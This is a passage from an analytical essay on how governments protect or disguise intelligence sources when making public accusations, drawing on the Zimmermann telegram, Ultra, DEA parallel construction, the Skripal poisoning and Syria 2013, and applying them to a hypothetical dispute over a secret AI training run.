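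States also withhold intelligence to get their way on other matters. In early March 2025, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. Sharing resumed about a week later, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. British newspapers reported that Washington had also told London not to pass American intelligence to Ukraine. If so, the third-party rule let the United States cut off much more than its own direct deliveries. In October 2026, Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) discussed a possible second cutoff.

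The evidence on restrictions among closer allies is less certain because much of it comes from anonymous officials. CBS News reported in August 2025 that the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had barred agencies from sharing intelligence about the Russia-Ukraine peace talks even with the other members of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in American strikes that it considered illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false. The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services spoke openly, telling the newspaper de Volkskrant in October 2025 that they now sometimes withheld information from the United States, citing concerns about politicization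 and human rights.

By September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) described a trend among US allies toward greater autonomy in intelligence. The US process for granting permission may also be getting slower. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported that sharing across the federal government and with Congress had slowed and sometimes temporarily stopped. A US diplomat might therefore struggle to get an answer from another US agency, even before asking the British government.

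The main argument against the third-party rule is that it can give a veto to whoever has the most to hide. The United States wanted to suppress paragraphs about its own treatment of Mohamed. C might refuse to release its chip records because they show its companies broke export rules, but say it was protecting a source. Washington would find that hard to disprove. US agencies have to give each other written reasons for a refusal, but a foreign government need not give any.

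South Korea lost some American intelligence for months, but by its own account it kept most of the relationship. So if Washington published C's records without permission, C would probably withhold some later reports rather than all of them. That loss might be acceptable if the release exposed a dangerous training run. But other suppliers would notice and might share less, and the next warning about B might have to come from one of them.

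## Hiding the source behind another source

Suppose Britain refuses to let Washington mention its informant in Orrin's planning office. Washington might still be able to make its case. It could look for a genuine second source, such as public records that point to the same training run. It could publish the finding without explanation and let readers wrongly assume that it came from a satellite. Or it could attribute the figure to an invented defector from B. Each would help hide the informant, but only the public records would give other governments something true to check. In practice, governments often combine the three.

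### The Zimmermann Telegram

In January 1917, Germany was about to start unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning. Its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, knew this might bring the neutral United States into the First World War. He sent Mexico a secret telegram proposing that, if the United States entered the war, Mexico should fight on Germany's side and take back Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

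Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cable at the start of the war, so the telegram took an indirect route. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in an NSA journal, reprints a German inquiry's account. On January 16, German officials gave the coded text to the US ambassador in Berlin, who forwarded it to Washington without knowing what it said. The German embassy in Washington deciphered it. The German mission in Mexico didn't have the same codebook, so the embassy put the text into an older code, 13040, and telegraphed it to Mexico on January 19.

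Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, intercepted the first version and read much of it. But Britain could not simply show it to the Americans, because Germany might then change its codes and the Americans would learn that Britain was reading American diplomatic messages. The decrypted text also had gaps, which might make the Americans doubt it.

Britain's head of naval intelligence, Reginald Hall, dealt with these problems by getting a second copy of the telegram. He used a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office to obtain the version that had arrived from Washington. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, British intelligence bribed a telegraph company employee. Room 40 had already worked out most of code 13040, so it could now fill the gaps. The Mexican copy also had a new date and heading, which would lead the Germans to look for a leak in Mexico.

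Britain held the telegram for more than two weeks, hoping that the submarine campaign alone would bring the United States into the war. On February 22, it gave a copy to the American ambassador in London, Walter Page, and told him it came from Mexico. The copy did come from Mexico, but saying so hid the fact that Britain had first read the message in American diplomatic traffic.

The US government then retrieved the coded telegram from Western Union's Washington office and sent it to London, where an American embassy official deciphered it with British keys. President Woodrow Wilson could truthfully say that his own people had obtained and deciphered it. After newspapers reported the telegram on March 1, the public heard a more misleading story, though accounts of that story differ. According to the NSA article, US officials said that explaining how they had obtained the telegram would endanger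 lives. If the Naval History and Heritage Command's account is right, the two governments lied by claiming that a British agent had stolen an uncoded copy in Mexico.

The German inquiry reported on April 4 and wrongly concluded that treason was more likely than a broken code, partly because of the American remark about lives in danger. The published date was January 19, so the investigators ruled out a break of the newer code used on January 16. They also doubted that anyone had broken code 13040, because the published text had no gaps. They expected Americans who could read the code to publish the telegram's serial number and signature to make it more believable. Washington lost some credibility with the public by leaving these out, but the omission helped to mislead Berlin. The inquiry then examined the 12 embassy officials who could have opened the file, all of whom were innocent.

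Many Americans suspected that the Zimmermann telegram was an Allied fake. The copy from Western Union proved that the German embassy had sent a coded message to Mexico, but the key that turned its numbers into words came from Britain, which wanted the United States in the war. The Americans could have tried the key on other German telegrams, since an invented key would have produced nonsense. But a public demonstration would have revealed to Germany that Britain had broken the code.

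Zimmermann made this unnecessary by admitting that he had written the telegram. He knew whether it was real and had good reason to deny it, so nobody could dismiss his word as British propaganda. His admission ended the doubt at the time, according to the Foreign Office Historians' *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), although a few people still question the telegram today. The United States declared war on April 6. A state that accuses a rival over AI should not expect the rival to confirm the accusation.

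### Ultra and the reconnaissance flight

During the Second World War, the Allies read many of the enemy's most secure ciphers and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. They could use it only in ways that did not reveal its source. Under British rules that the US War Department (1943) accepted, a commander could not attack a specific target he knew about from Ultra unless an aircraft or ground patrol had also been to look for it. A ship's crew who had seen a scout plane would then think the plane had found them.

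Other rules limited what could go into messages that the enemy might capture. Orders could not give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or name a ship that Ultra had revealed. Pilots could be told only what might have come from another source, such as air reconnaissance. A wartime instruction that NSA later released explains that an enemy who only suspects that someone is listening to his radio may do nothing. But if he learns that the listeners knew a unit's exact location on a particular night, he will change the code involved and probably others like it.

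A reconnaissance flight was a real second source because its crew looked for the target. Some other cover stories were false. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a postwar study by the US Communications Intelligence Board, lists "manufactured" reports from secret agents among the Allies' methods. In the Atlantic, the US Navy gave its ships the positions of German submarines and pretended they came from direction finding, which locates a transmitter from the bearing of its signal. The Germans concluded that the Allies had better long-range detection equipment.

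False sources also misled people on the Allied side. Early in the war, Britain disguised its best decrypts as reports from agents before sending them to officials. Some officials knew the truth and others guessed it, but a third group threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels," even though they were some of Britain's most reliable intelligence. Britain had dropped the practice by the end of 1943, apparently for unrelated political reasons.

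Intelligence officers with the US Ninth Air Force found a more honest method. When they learned something from Ultra, they searched less secret material for signs of the same thing. For example, radio traffic showed that ordinary German fighters were in the air whenever jets were flying, but not why. The officers knew from Ultra that the fighters were protecting the jets' airfields during takeoff and landing, so they could offer this explanation as a "guess" from the radio traffic.

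The guess was correct and the radio evidence was real, but the evidence did not justify the officers' confidence. One of them admitted that without Ultra they would have made many such judgments less firmly or not at all, because the other material was often fragmentary and ambiguous.

A's analysts could make the same mistake with Orrin. Suppose they already believe in the secret run and search 20 public records for signs of it. If each record has an independent 5 percent chance of looking suspicious even when B has kept to the limit, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If A publishes only that record, other governments will probably give it too much weight. To judge it properly, they would need to know what the other 19 showed.

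### Parallel construction in American courts

US law enforcement agencies similarly hide sources from defendants and judges. In a practice called parallel construction, investigators who learn something from a source they want to conceal find the evidence again by an ordinary method, then present the case as if it began that way.

The practice became widely known through the Reuters article *U.S. directs agents to cover up program used to investigate Americans* (Shiffman and Cooke, 2013). It described how the Special Operations Division of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) passes on tips from wiretaps, informants, a database of telephone records and intelligence intercepts. Some of the intercepts come from the NSA's work overseas, as the ABA Journal's *DEA unit funnels intelligence info to agents* noted. Documents that Reuters obtained directed agents to conceal from defense lawyers,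 and sometimes from prosecutors and judges, how such investigations began.

A former federal agent explained how this worked in a passage that the blog Little Green Footballs reproduced. The unit would tell agents to look for a certain vehicle at a certain truck stop. The agents would ask the state police to find an excuse to stop it and have a dog search it for drugs. After an arrest, the agents would pretend that the investigation had started with the traffic stop.

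Two senior DEA officials told Reuters that recreating an investigative trail was legal and that agents did it almost daily. The IRS once instructed its agents, in its manual, to leave tips from a DEA unit out of affidavits, court proceedings and investigative files, according to a later Reuters report quoted by EFF (2013).

Nobody outside the government knows how common the practice is, because it leaves little trace when it works. Human Rights Watch's *US Secret Evidence Erodes Fair Trial Rights* (2018) said only that the authorities "may be" regularly concealing the origins of evidence. The report behind that statement, *Dark Side*, opens with a judge considering an illegal search that led to a legal one. In such cases, US courts can sometimes exclude evidence from the legal search, but a defendant who never learns of the illegal search cannot ask them to.

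Criminal Legal News' *Parallel Construction* pointed out that concealment can also hide evidence that would help the defense. The original informant might have been wrong about other cases, or might have named someone else first. Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, said she had never heard of anything like the DEA's program, according to The Week's *The DEA is secretly spying on you, too*.

A laboratory can test the drugs no matter who sent the police to the truck, as the DEA's defenders could point out. The test would establish what was in the truck, but it wouldn't help a court decide whether the search was lawful or whether investigators ignored evidence that pointed elsewhere. A foreign government shown evidence about B's training run would have even less power to answer such questions, because it could not order A's officials to testify.

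### Finding the same facts in public

A state has less need for a false story if the fact it wants to reveal has also left public traces. Analysts who know what to look for can buy commercial satellite images or search shipping and company records. Others can then repeat the work with the same material.

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, supports research of this kind on a public website called Tearline. NGA's *About Tearline* describes the site's articles as unclassified work by academic and nonprofit contributors who use open research and commercial imagery. The articles are not extracts from secret reports, although the site's name suggests that they are. NGA pays for the contributors' access to 15 years of archived images from companies such as Maxar and Planet. One article used satellite images and interviews with former detainees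 to show that a North Korean prison camp was still active, although NGA noted that officials had announced its closure 20 years earlier. Pfrommer and Burke, in *Geolocating Explosive Growth in Preschools in Western China Due to 'Re-education' Policies*, studied 20 facilities that appeared to house Uighur children.

NGA says it has no editorial control and comments only on method and language. The project's stated aims include producing work that agencies can cite and building public trust, but not providing cover for particular secrets. A suspicious government might still ask who chose the topic, since an agency that pays for the images could steer a researcher toward a site it already knows about. Even then, anyone could check what the images showed.

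The releases on North Korean arms show how much outsiders can confirm. On October 13, 2023, the United States said that North Korea had recently sent Russia more than 1,000 containers of military equipment and munitions. The White House published images of 300 containers at the North Korean port of Najin, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says North Korea Shipped Arms to Russia*. It also released a map that named the ship *Angara* and traced the route to the Russian port of Dunay and then by rail to Tikhoretsk, a town near the Black Sea, according to the Washington Examiner's *North Korea recently provided Russia with military equipment* (2023).

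With this much detail, private researchers knew where to look. Three days later, RUSI's *North Korea may be sending arms to Russia for Ukraine war* (2023) reported that satellite images showed two ships, not one, making at least five round trips since mid-August, which was more voyages than the White House had disclosed. RUSI is a research institute in London. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington also followed up the release, and its *Ongoing Arms Transfer Activity at Najin Port* noted that the news service NK News had made similar findings. In a separate study, CSIS examined images of Najin from every week between October 10 and November 30 and found that the port was still very active.

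These studies strongly supported the claim about the route but gave much less support to the claim about the cargo. Satellite images cannot show what is inside a closed container, and the Asia Business Daily's *US Reveals Evidence of Russia-North Korea Arms Deal* reported that the White House spokesman John Kirby did not say what types of weapons the containers held. The White House later raised its estimate to more than 10,000 containers between September and late February. CSIS found continuing voyages in hundreds of commercial images, but a count of voyages does not give the number of containers. Other evidence about the cargo came from Ukraine, whose prosecutor general accused Russia of firing at least 24 North Korean missiles. Satellite images of an AI data center would also fail to show what is happening inside.

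### When the real source comes out

A leak, a trial or a historian may reveal the source that a government tried to hide. If A had relied on public records about Orrin, those records would still be genuine after a journalist discovered the informant, though critics could fairly ask which other records A had searched. Similarly, RUSI's count of voyages would be just as accurate if it turned out that an American agent in Najin had first reported the shipments.

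If A had let readers assume a satellite was involved, it could truthfully say that it had never claimed this. Some governments would still feel misled and read A's next statement more suspiciously. The damage would depend on whether other evidence supported the finding. The British government revealed little about Room 40 for almost ten years, and by then Zimmermann's admission meant that nobody had to trust the British account.

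An invented defector would be much worse, because B could expose the lie while the dispute was still going on. B's officials would know who had left the country and might be able to show that the defector did not exist. Undecided states might then also believe B's false denial of the training run. If A later presented a real defector, it would have to prove that he existed.

The size of this loss of trust is hard to estimate. The Allies' cover stories for the Zimmermann telegram and Ultra held until after the wars ended, so neither case shows what happens when a rival exposes a false source early enough to benefit from it. But A would have few ways to regain trust, because the most convincing proof that its figure was real would require revealing the informant it had lied to protect.

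## Briefing allies in private: the Skripal poisoning, 2018

A government can protect an intelligence source by limiting who hears the intelligence, rather than by disguising where it came from. Britain did this in March 2018, after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, when it told its allies in private what it would not publish and asked them to act together. About three weeks after the attack, the allies began what Prime Minister Theresa May called the largest collective expulsion of Russian intelligence officers in history.

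### From the attack to the expulsions

On March 4, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the center of Salisbury. Skripal had been an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia had imprisoned him for spying, then pardoned him and let him move to Britain in a 2010 prisoner exchange. Scientists at Porton Down, a British defense laboratory near Salisbury, identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed in secret.

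On March 12, May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible, a phrase British analysts use for a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Update on UK response to the Salisbury Incident* (2018), she based this on Russia's capability and its record of assassinations. Her government gave Russia 24 hours to respond. Two days later, she dropped the qualification and told members that there was "no alternative conclusion" except that the Russian state was culpable, according to UK Parliament's *Statement* (2018). She also expelled 23 Russian diplomats as undeclared intelligence officers. The main public change between the two statements was that Russia had offered no explanation, which is weak evidence because an innocent government might also ignore an ultimatum.

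Meanwhile, Britain was briefing its allies. On March 15, May's national security adviser, Mark Sedwill, spoke to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body. On March 19, the EU's foreign ministers expressed "unqualified solidarity" with Britain but did not blame Russia. On March 22, May gave EU leaders a detailed account of the evidence at a summit in Brussels, according to HuffPost UK's *European Council Agrees “Highly Likely” Russia Responsible For Salisbury Attack*. Agence Europe's *Europeans say only plausible option is Moscow's responsibility in Salisbury attack* reported that the leaders debated it for three hours and went further than their ministers had. The European Council (2018) agreed that Russia was highly likely to be responsible and that there was "no plausible alternative explanation."

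May (2018) announced in *PM Commons statement on National Security and Russia* on March 26 that 18 countries would expel more than 100 Russian intelligence officers. Fifteen of the countries were EU members, and the others were the United States, Canada and Ukraine. Her office soon raised the count to 23 countries and more than 115 officers, not including the 23 Britain expelled, according to PoliticsHome's *More than 115 Russian spies booted out of countries around the world*. Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025) gives a later total of 153 diplomats and 28 countries.

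The allies did all this before anyone outside Britain had confirmed what the poison was. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) records that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty banning such weapons, had a team in Salisbury from March 19 to 23. The team was therefore still collecting samples when the EU leaders met, and the OPCW did not report until April 12. Lord Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge, led the public inquiry into the one death the poison caused.

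### Sedwill's letter to NATO

What Sedwill and May said in the closed meetings is still secret. The best guide is a letter that Sedwill sent to NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, on April 13, which Britain made public. Forces News' *Russia Poisoning* reprints it in full. In the letter, Sedwill argued that only Russia had the technical means, operational experience and motive for the attack. He used both evidence that was already public and intelligence that Britain had not released before.

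| Sedwill's claim | Could a reader check it in April 2018? |
|---|---|
| The poison was a Novichok of high purity | Yes. OPCW laboratories had confirmed it, and every NATO government had their full report |
| The highest concentrations were on Skripal's front door handle | No. The measurements were British |
| The Soviet Union developed Novichoks | Yes. Russian scientists had described the program in public years earlier |
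| Russia had made and stockpiled small quantities within the last decade | No |
| Russia had studied door handles as a way to deliver nerve agents, and had trained special units | No |
| Russia had a record of state-sponsored assassination | Partly. A British public inquiry had reported on the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in London, but Sedwill gave no details of the more recent cases |
| GRU hackers had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts in 2013 | No |

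A skeptical reader could have accepted every checkable claim in the table and still doubted that Russia was responsible. Sedwill himself pointed out that Porton Down's analysis "does not identify the country or laboratory of origin." To attribute the Novichok to Russia, he had to rule out other sources. He thought it highly unlikely that any other former Soviet republic had kept an offensive chemical weapons program, and unlikely that criminals or terrorists could make the poison. He did not discuss laboratories elsewhere, although researchers in several countries had identified specific Novichoks, and Russia had already suggested Slovakia, Sweden and the Czech Republic as possible sources. Unlike a reader of the letter, an ally could have asked him about those laboratories in a meeting.

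Sedwill blurred details much as the writer of a tearline does. He said that the tests began "during the 2000s," and he described the stockpiles as "small" and the units as "special." He attributed his account of the Soviet program to "credible open-source reporting and intelligence" without separating the two, so a reader cannot tell which parts came from a scientist's published account and which from a spy. He also seems to have misdated Skripal's conviction, one of the few details that anyone could look up. He put it in 2004, whereas the public reports that Hughes cites put the trial in 2006. The date does not affect the argument about motive, but a rival can use this kind of slip.

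The Russian embassy in London dismissed the case as speculation and "unverifiable intelligence," according to TASS's *May adviser’s letter contains no proof of Russia’s complicity in Skripal case*. Four of the claims in the table could fairly be called unverifiable, but that did not make them false.

### The governments that hesitated

On March 14, French government spokesman Benjamin Griveaux said that France wanted proof before deciding how to respond. The next day, President Emmanuel Macron and the German and American leaders said in a joint statement that they shared Britain's assessment, and noted that Britain had briefed its allies thoroughly. The private evidence may have persuaded Macron, or he may have been reluctant to break publicly with an ally over a chemical attack. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

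Austria endorsed the European Council's statement on Russian responsibility but expelled nobody, citing its neutrality and its wish to keep channels to Moscow open. EEAS's *Salisbury attack* (2018), a page from the EU's diplomatic service, reported that 17 EU countries had expelled diplomats, so about ten members had blamed Russia without expelling anyone. New Zealand gave a more unusual reason for expelling nobody, saying that it had looked for undeclared Russian intelligence officers and found none.

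None of these governments said that the evidence was too weak, and more intelligence would probably not have changed Austria's decision. Before disclosing intelligence, a state should find out whether its allies doubt the facts or object to the consequences of acting on them, since better evidence can help only with doubts about the facts.

The expulsions are not very good evidence of belief either. The United States expelled 60 people and Ukraine 13, but no other ally expelled more than four, which was an easy way to show solidarity. Donald Tusk, the European Council's president, described the EU expulsions as a direct follow-up to the summit's decision to react "within a common framework," according to European Interest's *Tusk explains EU’s response to Salisbury attack*. Some governments may have joined mainly because others did. All 18 countries on May's first list were in Europe or North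 America, so the case offers little evidence about how to persuade undecided states.

### What the private meetings gained and cost

Sedwill offered Stoltenberg and the allies further briefings even after his letter was public, so they could still ask him about whatever it left open. Closed meetings also made it easier for the listeners to change their minds. Griveaux had expressed his doubts in public, so everyone saw France change its position. A minister who raised the same doubts in a closed meeting could drop them a few days later without explaining why.

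The EU's shift between March 19 and March 22 is the best sign that the briefings mattered. It isn't conclusive, because Macron and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had taken Britain's side before the summit (The Moscow Times, 2018), and their support must have influenced smaller states.

The main drawback was that parliaments and voters had to trust what their governments told them. On March 14, a spokesman for Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition, said that Corbyn had not yet seen enough evidence to blame the Russian state. The spokesman cited Iraq as a reason to distrust intelligence presented to the public (Cowburn 2018). Several of Corbyn's own members of Parliament disagreed and backed a motion supporting May, though most people on both sides had not seen the evidence.

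Private briefing can also make a case look better supported than it is. On March 26, May told Parliament that the European Council unanimously shared her government's view that Russia was responsible. But many of those leaders had relied on what Britain told them. If the British assessment had been wrong, most of them would probably have been wrong for the same reason, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than 27 separate investigations would have been.

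Sharing evidence may also have given Russia more places to look for it. Dutch military intelligence later reported that in April 2018 it had caught GRU officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague trying to hack into the OPCW's computers. Hughes could not examine the report, but he thought the attempt might show that Russia wanted to learn what evidence the OPCW had.

### How the claims held up

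The strongest new physical evidence came from a second poisoning. On June 30, in nearby Amesbury, Charlie Rowley gave his partner, Dawn Sturgess, what he thought was a bottle of perfume. She sprayed it on her wrists and died on July 8. OPCW laboratories found that the bottle contained the same type of Novichok as in Salisbury, at 97 to 98 percent purity. Later British tests showed that the two samples were highly likely to have come from the same batch. The OPCW did not assign blame for either poisoning.

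According to NATO (2018), Sedwill went back to the North Atlantic Council on September 5 to report that there was enough evidence to charge two Russians. Britain later charged a third, and Russia refuses to extradite any of them. All three had traveled under false names, and the investigative group Bellingcat began publishing their real ones that autumn.

Hughes was sure that they were Aleksandr Mishkin, Anatoliy Chepiga and Denis Sergeev, and set out the evidence at length. The passport Mishkin used as "Alexander Petrov" had the same photograph and date of birth as his genuine one. He and Chepiga had given Dutch visa officials bank letters showing the same account number and the same balance, down to the kopek. Published photographs showed Chepiga at a wedding where the bride's father was the general in charge of a GRU unit. The two men had visited the area around Skripal's house four times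 on March 3 and 4. They told Russian television they were tourists, but the house is in a residential area, well away from the city center.

The visa files came from governments, and the wedding photographs were publicly available. They were more specific about who had carried out the attack than anything in Sedwill's letter.

Hughes also examined some of the intelligence behind the letter in closed hearings. He found that it supported the claim about Russia's stockpile, and he was sure that Russia had possessed Novichoks until at least 2018. The door handle claim was accurate but less striking than it looked. Russia was known to have considered several delivery methods, and Sedwill named only the one that matched the attack. A long list of methods would have matched many possible attacks, so readers who did not know about the others probably gave the match too much weight.

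The email hacking was also weak evidence of a plan to kill Sergei Skripal, because Russia would probably have spied on the Skripals anyway. In July 2025, Britain named the GRU officers it held responsible for the hacking. Hughes thought it "scarcely surprising" that Russia would take an interest in the daughter of a spy it had released, and he did not think the hacking should have led anyone to expect a murder attempt.

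Hughes concluded that the evidence of a Russian state attack was "overwhelming," and that the attack would not have happened without President Vladimir Putin's approval. He inferred Putin's approval largely from how Russia is governed, although he also took secret material into account. That material remains secret. The closed hearings excluded the public, the press and most of the inquiry's formal participants, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Dawn Sturgess (Lord Hughes) Independent Inquiry*, and one section of the report is also secret. Russia still denies the allegations. A government that distrusts Britain might also distrust a British judge, but it could read the open evidence, which Hughes considered more than enough to show that the three men were responsible.

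Britain's allies were therefore right to believe it in March 2018, but the best public evidence arrived about six months after they had acted. A state with proof of a secret training run might persuade its allies just as quickly, but it would have more trouble backing up its case afterwards. Britain could invite international experts to test the poison because the attack took place on British soil, whereas the computers used for an illegal training run would be in the rival's own data center.

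## Publishing a national assessment: Syria, 2013

A government that needs votes in its own parliament, or support from states it cannot brief, has to make at least part of its case in public. It can do this by publishing a national assessment, which sets out its intelligence agencies' conclusions and some of their reasons. In 2013, Britain, the United States and France each published one about the same chemical attack in Syria. Outsiders have since checked many of the details, so readers can see which claims held up.

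### From photographs to conclusions

On October 25, 1962, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council enlarged U-2 photographs of the missile sites in Cuba. Delegates could see that something had appeared on empty ground, but they needed American analysts to tell them what it was. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, replied that Stevenson had presented false photographic evidence at the UN before. Stevenson had done so in April 1961, when he showed a General Assembly committee a picture of a bomber and said that Cuban defectors had flown it, unaware that the CIA had painted the plane in Cuban colors. The Soviet leader ended the argument over the missile sites on October 28, 1962, by agreeing to remove the missiles.

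Before the invasion of Iraq, the United States mainly published conclusions. A secret National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 concluded, with a dissent, that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and was pursuing a nuclear program. According to Dudding's *Spinning Secrets*, the Bush administration released an unclassified summary days before Congress was due to vote on the war. The summary left out all dissents and exaggerated the findings. It also dropped the words "we judge that" from the opening sentence, which presented an opinion as fact. In July 2003, after the war had begun and no weapons had been found, George W. Bush declassified the estimate's main judgments to answer a critic. A heavily censored version of the whole text followed in 2004.

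The British government made a similar cut in its September 2002 dossier. It wrote that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but left out that the underlying report probably concerned only battlefield munitions.

On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played recordings of intercepted calls for the Security Council and showed it satellite photographs. He used drawings to show mobile biological weapons laboratories because no photographs of them existed. The description of the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Powell told the council that his conclusions were based on "solid intelligence," although his own department's analysts had objected to several claims in his drafts. Iraq was still the obvious comparison in 2013, and the memory of it made some governments slower to believe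 American warnings about Ukraine in 2022.

### Three accounts of one attack

Early on August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit opposition-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. Britain published its assessment, the Joint Intelligence Committee's *Syria* (2013), on August 29. It consisted of a letter to Prime Minister David Cameron from the chairman of the committee, which agrees on British intelligence judgments, and a one-page annex. The White House published its *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* on August 30. France released its declassified synthesis on September 2 (Los Angeles Times' *France releases new, 'undeniable' evidence against Syria* (2013)).

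| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,429, including at least 426 children ("preliminary") | At least 350 | At least 281 visible in videos; other estimates of about 1,500 |
| Evidence | Informants, intercepts, satellites, 100 videos, medical and social media reports | Videos and other public reports, 14 earlier attacks, a "limited but growing" body of intelligence | Videos, doctors' accounts, a secret French source, the history of Syria's weapons program |
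| Confidence that the Syrian government was responsible | "High confidence" | "Highly likely" | No formal scale, but no doubt expressed |
| Withheld | Intercept transcripts and satellite data; Congress and key partners received more | "Highly sensitive" intelligence that Cameron had seen | Which agencies collected the intelligence, and how |

The American document was the most specific. According to the White House, chemical weapons personnel had worked in the suburb of Adra from August 18, near a site the government used for mixing sarin. The White House also said that satellites had detected rocket launches about 90 minutes before the first report of a chemical attack on social media, and that in intercepted communications a senior official had confirmed the government's use of chemical weapons and worried that UN inspectors would find evidence. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons specialist,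 wrote in The Trench's *US assessment of chemical weapons attack near Damascus* that this was the first credible account from any government, mainly because its details were "falsifiable."

The details also led Zanders to ask, in a later post on The Trench, why the United States had not warned anyone if it had watched three days of preparations. It had probably recorded the communications but not read them in time. Just Security notes that American agencies went back through stored intercepts after the attack. The White House's statement that it had "collected" the intelligence beforehand was probably accurate but easy to misread.

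Just Security also quotes a press account of the key intercept, in which a defense ministry official made panicked calls to the leader of a chemical weapons unit, demanding answers. If that account is right, the calls are strong evidence that government forces carried out the attack but weaker evidence about who ordered it, because the official may have been surprised by the attack. Readers could not have learned this from the published summary.

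The British case was mostly an argument by elimination. The committee found no credible evidence that the opposition had chemical weapons, and concluded there was no plausible alternative to government responsibility. It had high confidence in all its findings except the government's motive, and admitted there was "no obvious political or military trigger" for a larger attack while UN inspectors were in the country.

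France's document gave more space to the history of the Syrian program. An unnamed French official said that two intelligence agencies had written the document from satellite images, videos, sources on the ground and samples from attacks in April, according to an Associated Press story in the Sun Journal. The published text cited videos, doctors' accounts and outside evaluations but did not name the agencies or explain how they had collected the rest of their evidence.

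The agreement of three governments was weaker support than it looked, because the British committee had "worked in concert" with American intelligence and all three governments relied partly on the same videos.

### Why the death tolls differ

The highest estimate was about five times the lowest, largely because the governments counted different things. French analysts counted 281 bodies in videos, so they missed anyone who had not been filmed. The British minimum was close to the 355 deaths that Doctors Without Borders, a medical charity, had reported from three hospitals. Hospital figures miss people who died at home, as many probably did. Two brothers later told UN inspectors that they were the only survivors among 40 relatives who lived in one building. The Violations Documentation Center, a Syrian group, documented at least 900 civilian deaths, according to EA WorldView.

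The White House did not explain how it reached 1,429. It repeated the charity's figure of about 3,600 patients, without naming the charity, but left out the 355 deaths.

All these figures could be correct, because a minimum of 350 is consistent with a total of 1,429. But a skeptic could present them as a contradiction between allies, and the White House made this easier by giving an exact number without explaining how analysts had reached it. It could have given a range and a sentence on the method without compromising any sources.

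### Votes in London and Washington

On August 29, the day of the British letter and the day before the American assessment, the House of Commons debated the attack and rejected Cameron's motion by 285 votes to 272. The motion would have supported military action in principle and required a second vote before British forces took part. Many who voted against it accepted that the Syrian government was probably responsible but wanted to wait for the UN inspectors or feared another war, so the result is an imperfect measure of whether they believed the letter.

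The caveat about motive hurt Cameron's case. The Independent's *Beyond reasonable doubt?* asked why Syria would launch such an attack with UN inspectors in a hotel a dozen miles away, and said the committee had not answered. The British government had published too few doubts about its intelligence in 2002, but in 2013 it published an important one, which its opponents used against it. That is not a reason to have hidden the doubt, since the inspectors' presence was public knowledge and critics would have raised the question of motive anyway.

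According to the transcript in Lewis (2013), *Foreign Affairs*, the Conservative MP Julian Lewis asked Cameron to show the secret intelligence to members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee so that they could check it. The members already had top-secret clearance, and some supported military action while others opposed it. If both groups had found the intelligence convincing, other MPs would have had a better reason to trust it than Cameron's word.

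In Washington, Barack Obama asked Congress on August 31 to authorize a strike. Members could read more than the public, but this did not always help him. Senator Tom Harkin, a fellow Democrat, called the evidence "circumstantial" after a classified briefing. Representative Alan Grayson complained that even the classified document given to members was only a 12-page summary. Polls showed overwhelming opposition to a strike, and Schofield (2014), in *New Analysis of Rocket Used In Syria Chemical Attack Undercuts U.S. Claims*, doubted that Congress would have approved one. The full Congress never voted, because Syria agreed in September to give up its chemical weapons under a plan negotiated by Russia and the United States. The threat of force probably did more to produce that agreement than the published evidence did.

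Russia blamed the opposition for the attack and kept to that position, as the British committee had predicted. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed the accusations as claims by "terrorists" and "arbitrary videos posted on the Internet." He could ignore the intercepts because nobody outside a few governments had heard them. Skeptics could also point to older American mistakes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recalled that in 1981 the United States had accused the Soviet Union and Vietnam of using a toxic "Yellow Rain" that turned out to be bee feces.

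### How far the rockets could fly

The most serious technical challenge concerned Zamalka, the eastern suburb where the attackers released the most sarin. On September 3, Secretary of State John Kerry told senators that the opposition could not have carried out such a strike, "particularly from the heart of regime territory." The White House had also published a map of the areas each side held. Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculated that the rockets could not have reached Zamalka from the heart of the regime territory shown on that map.

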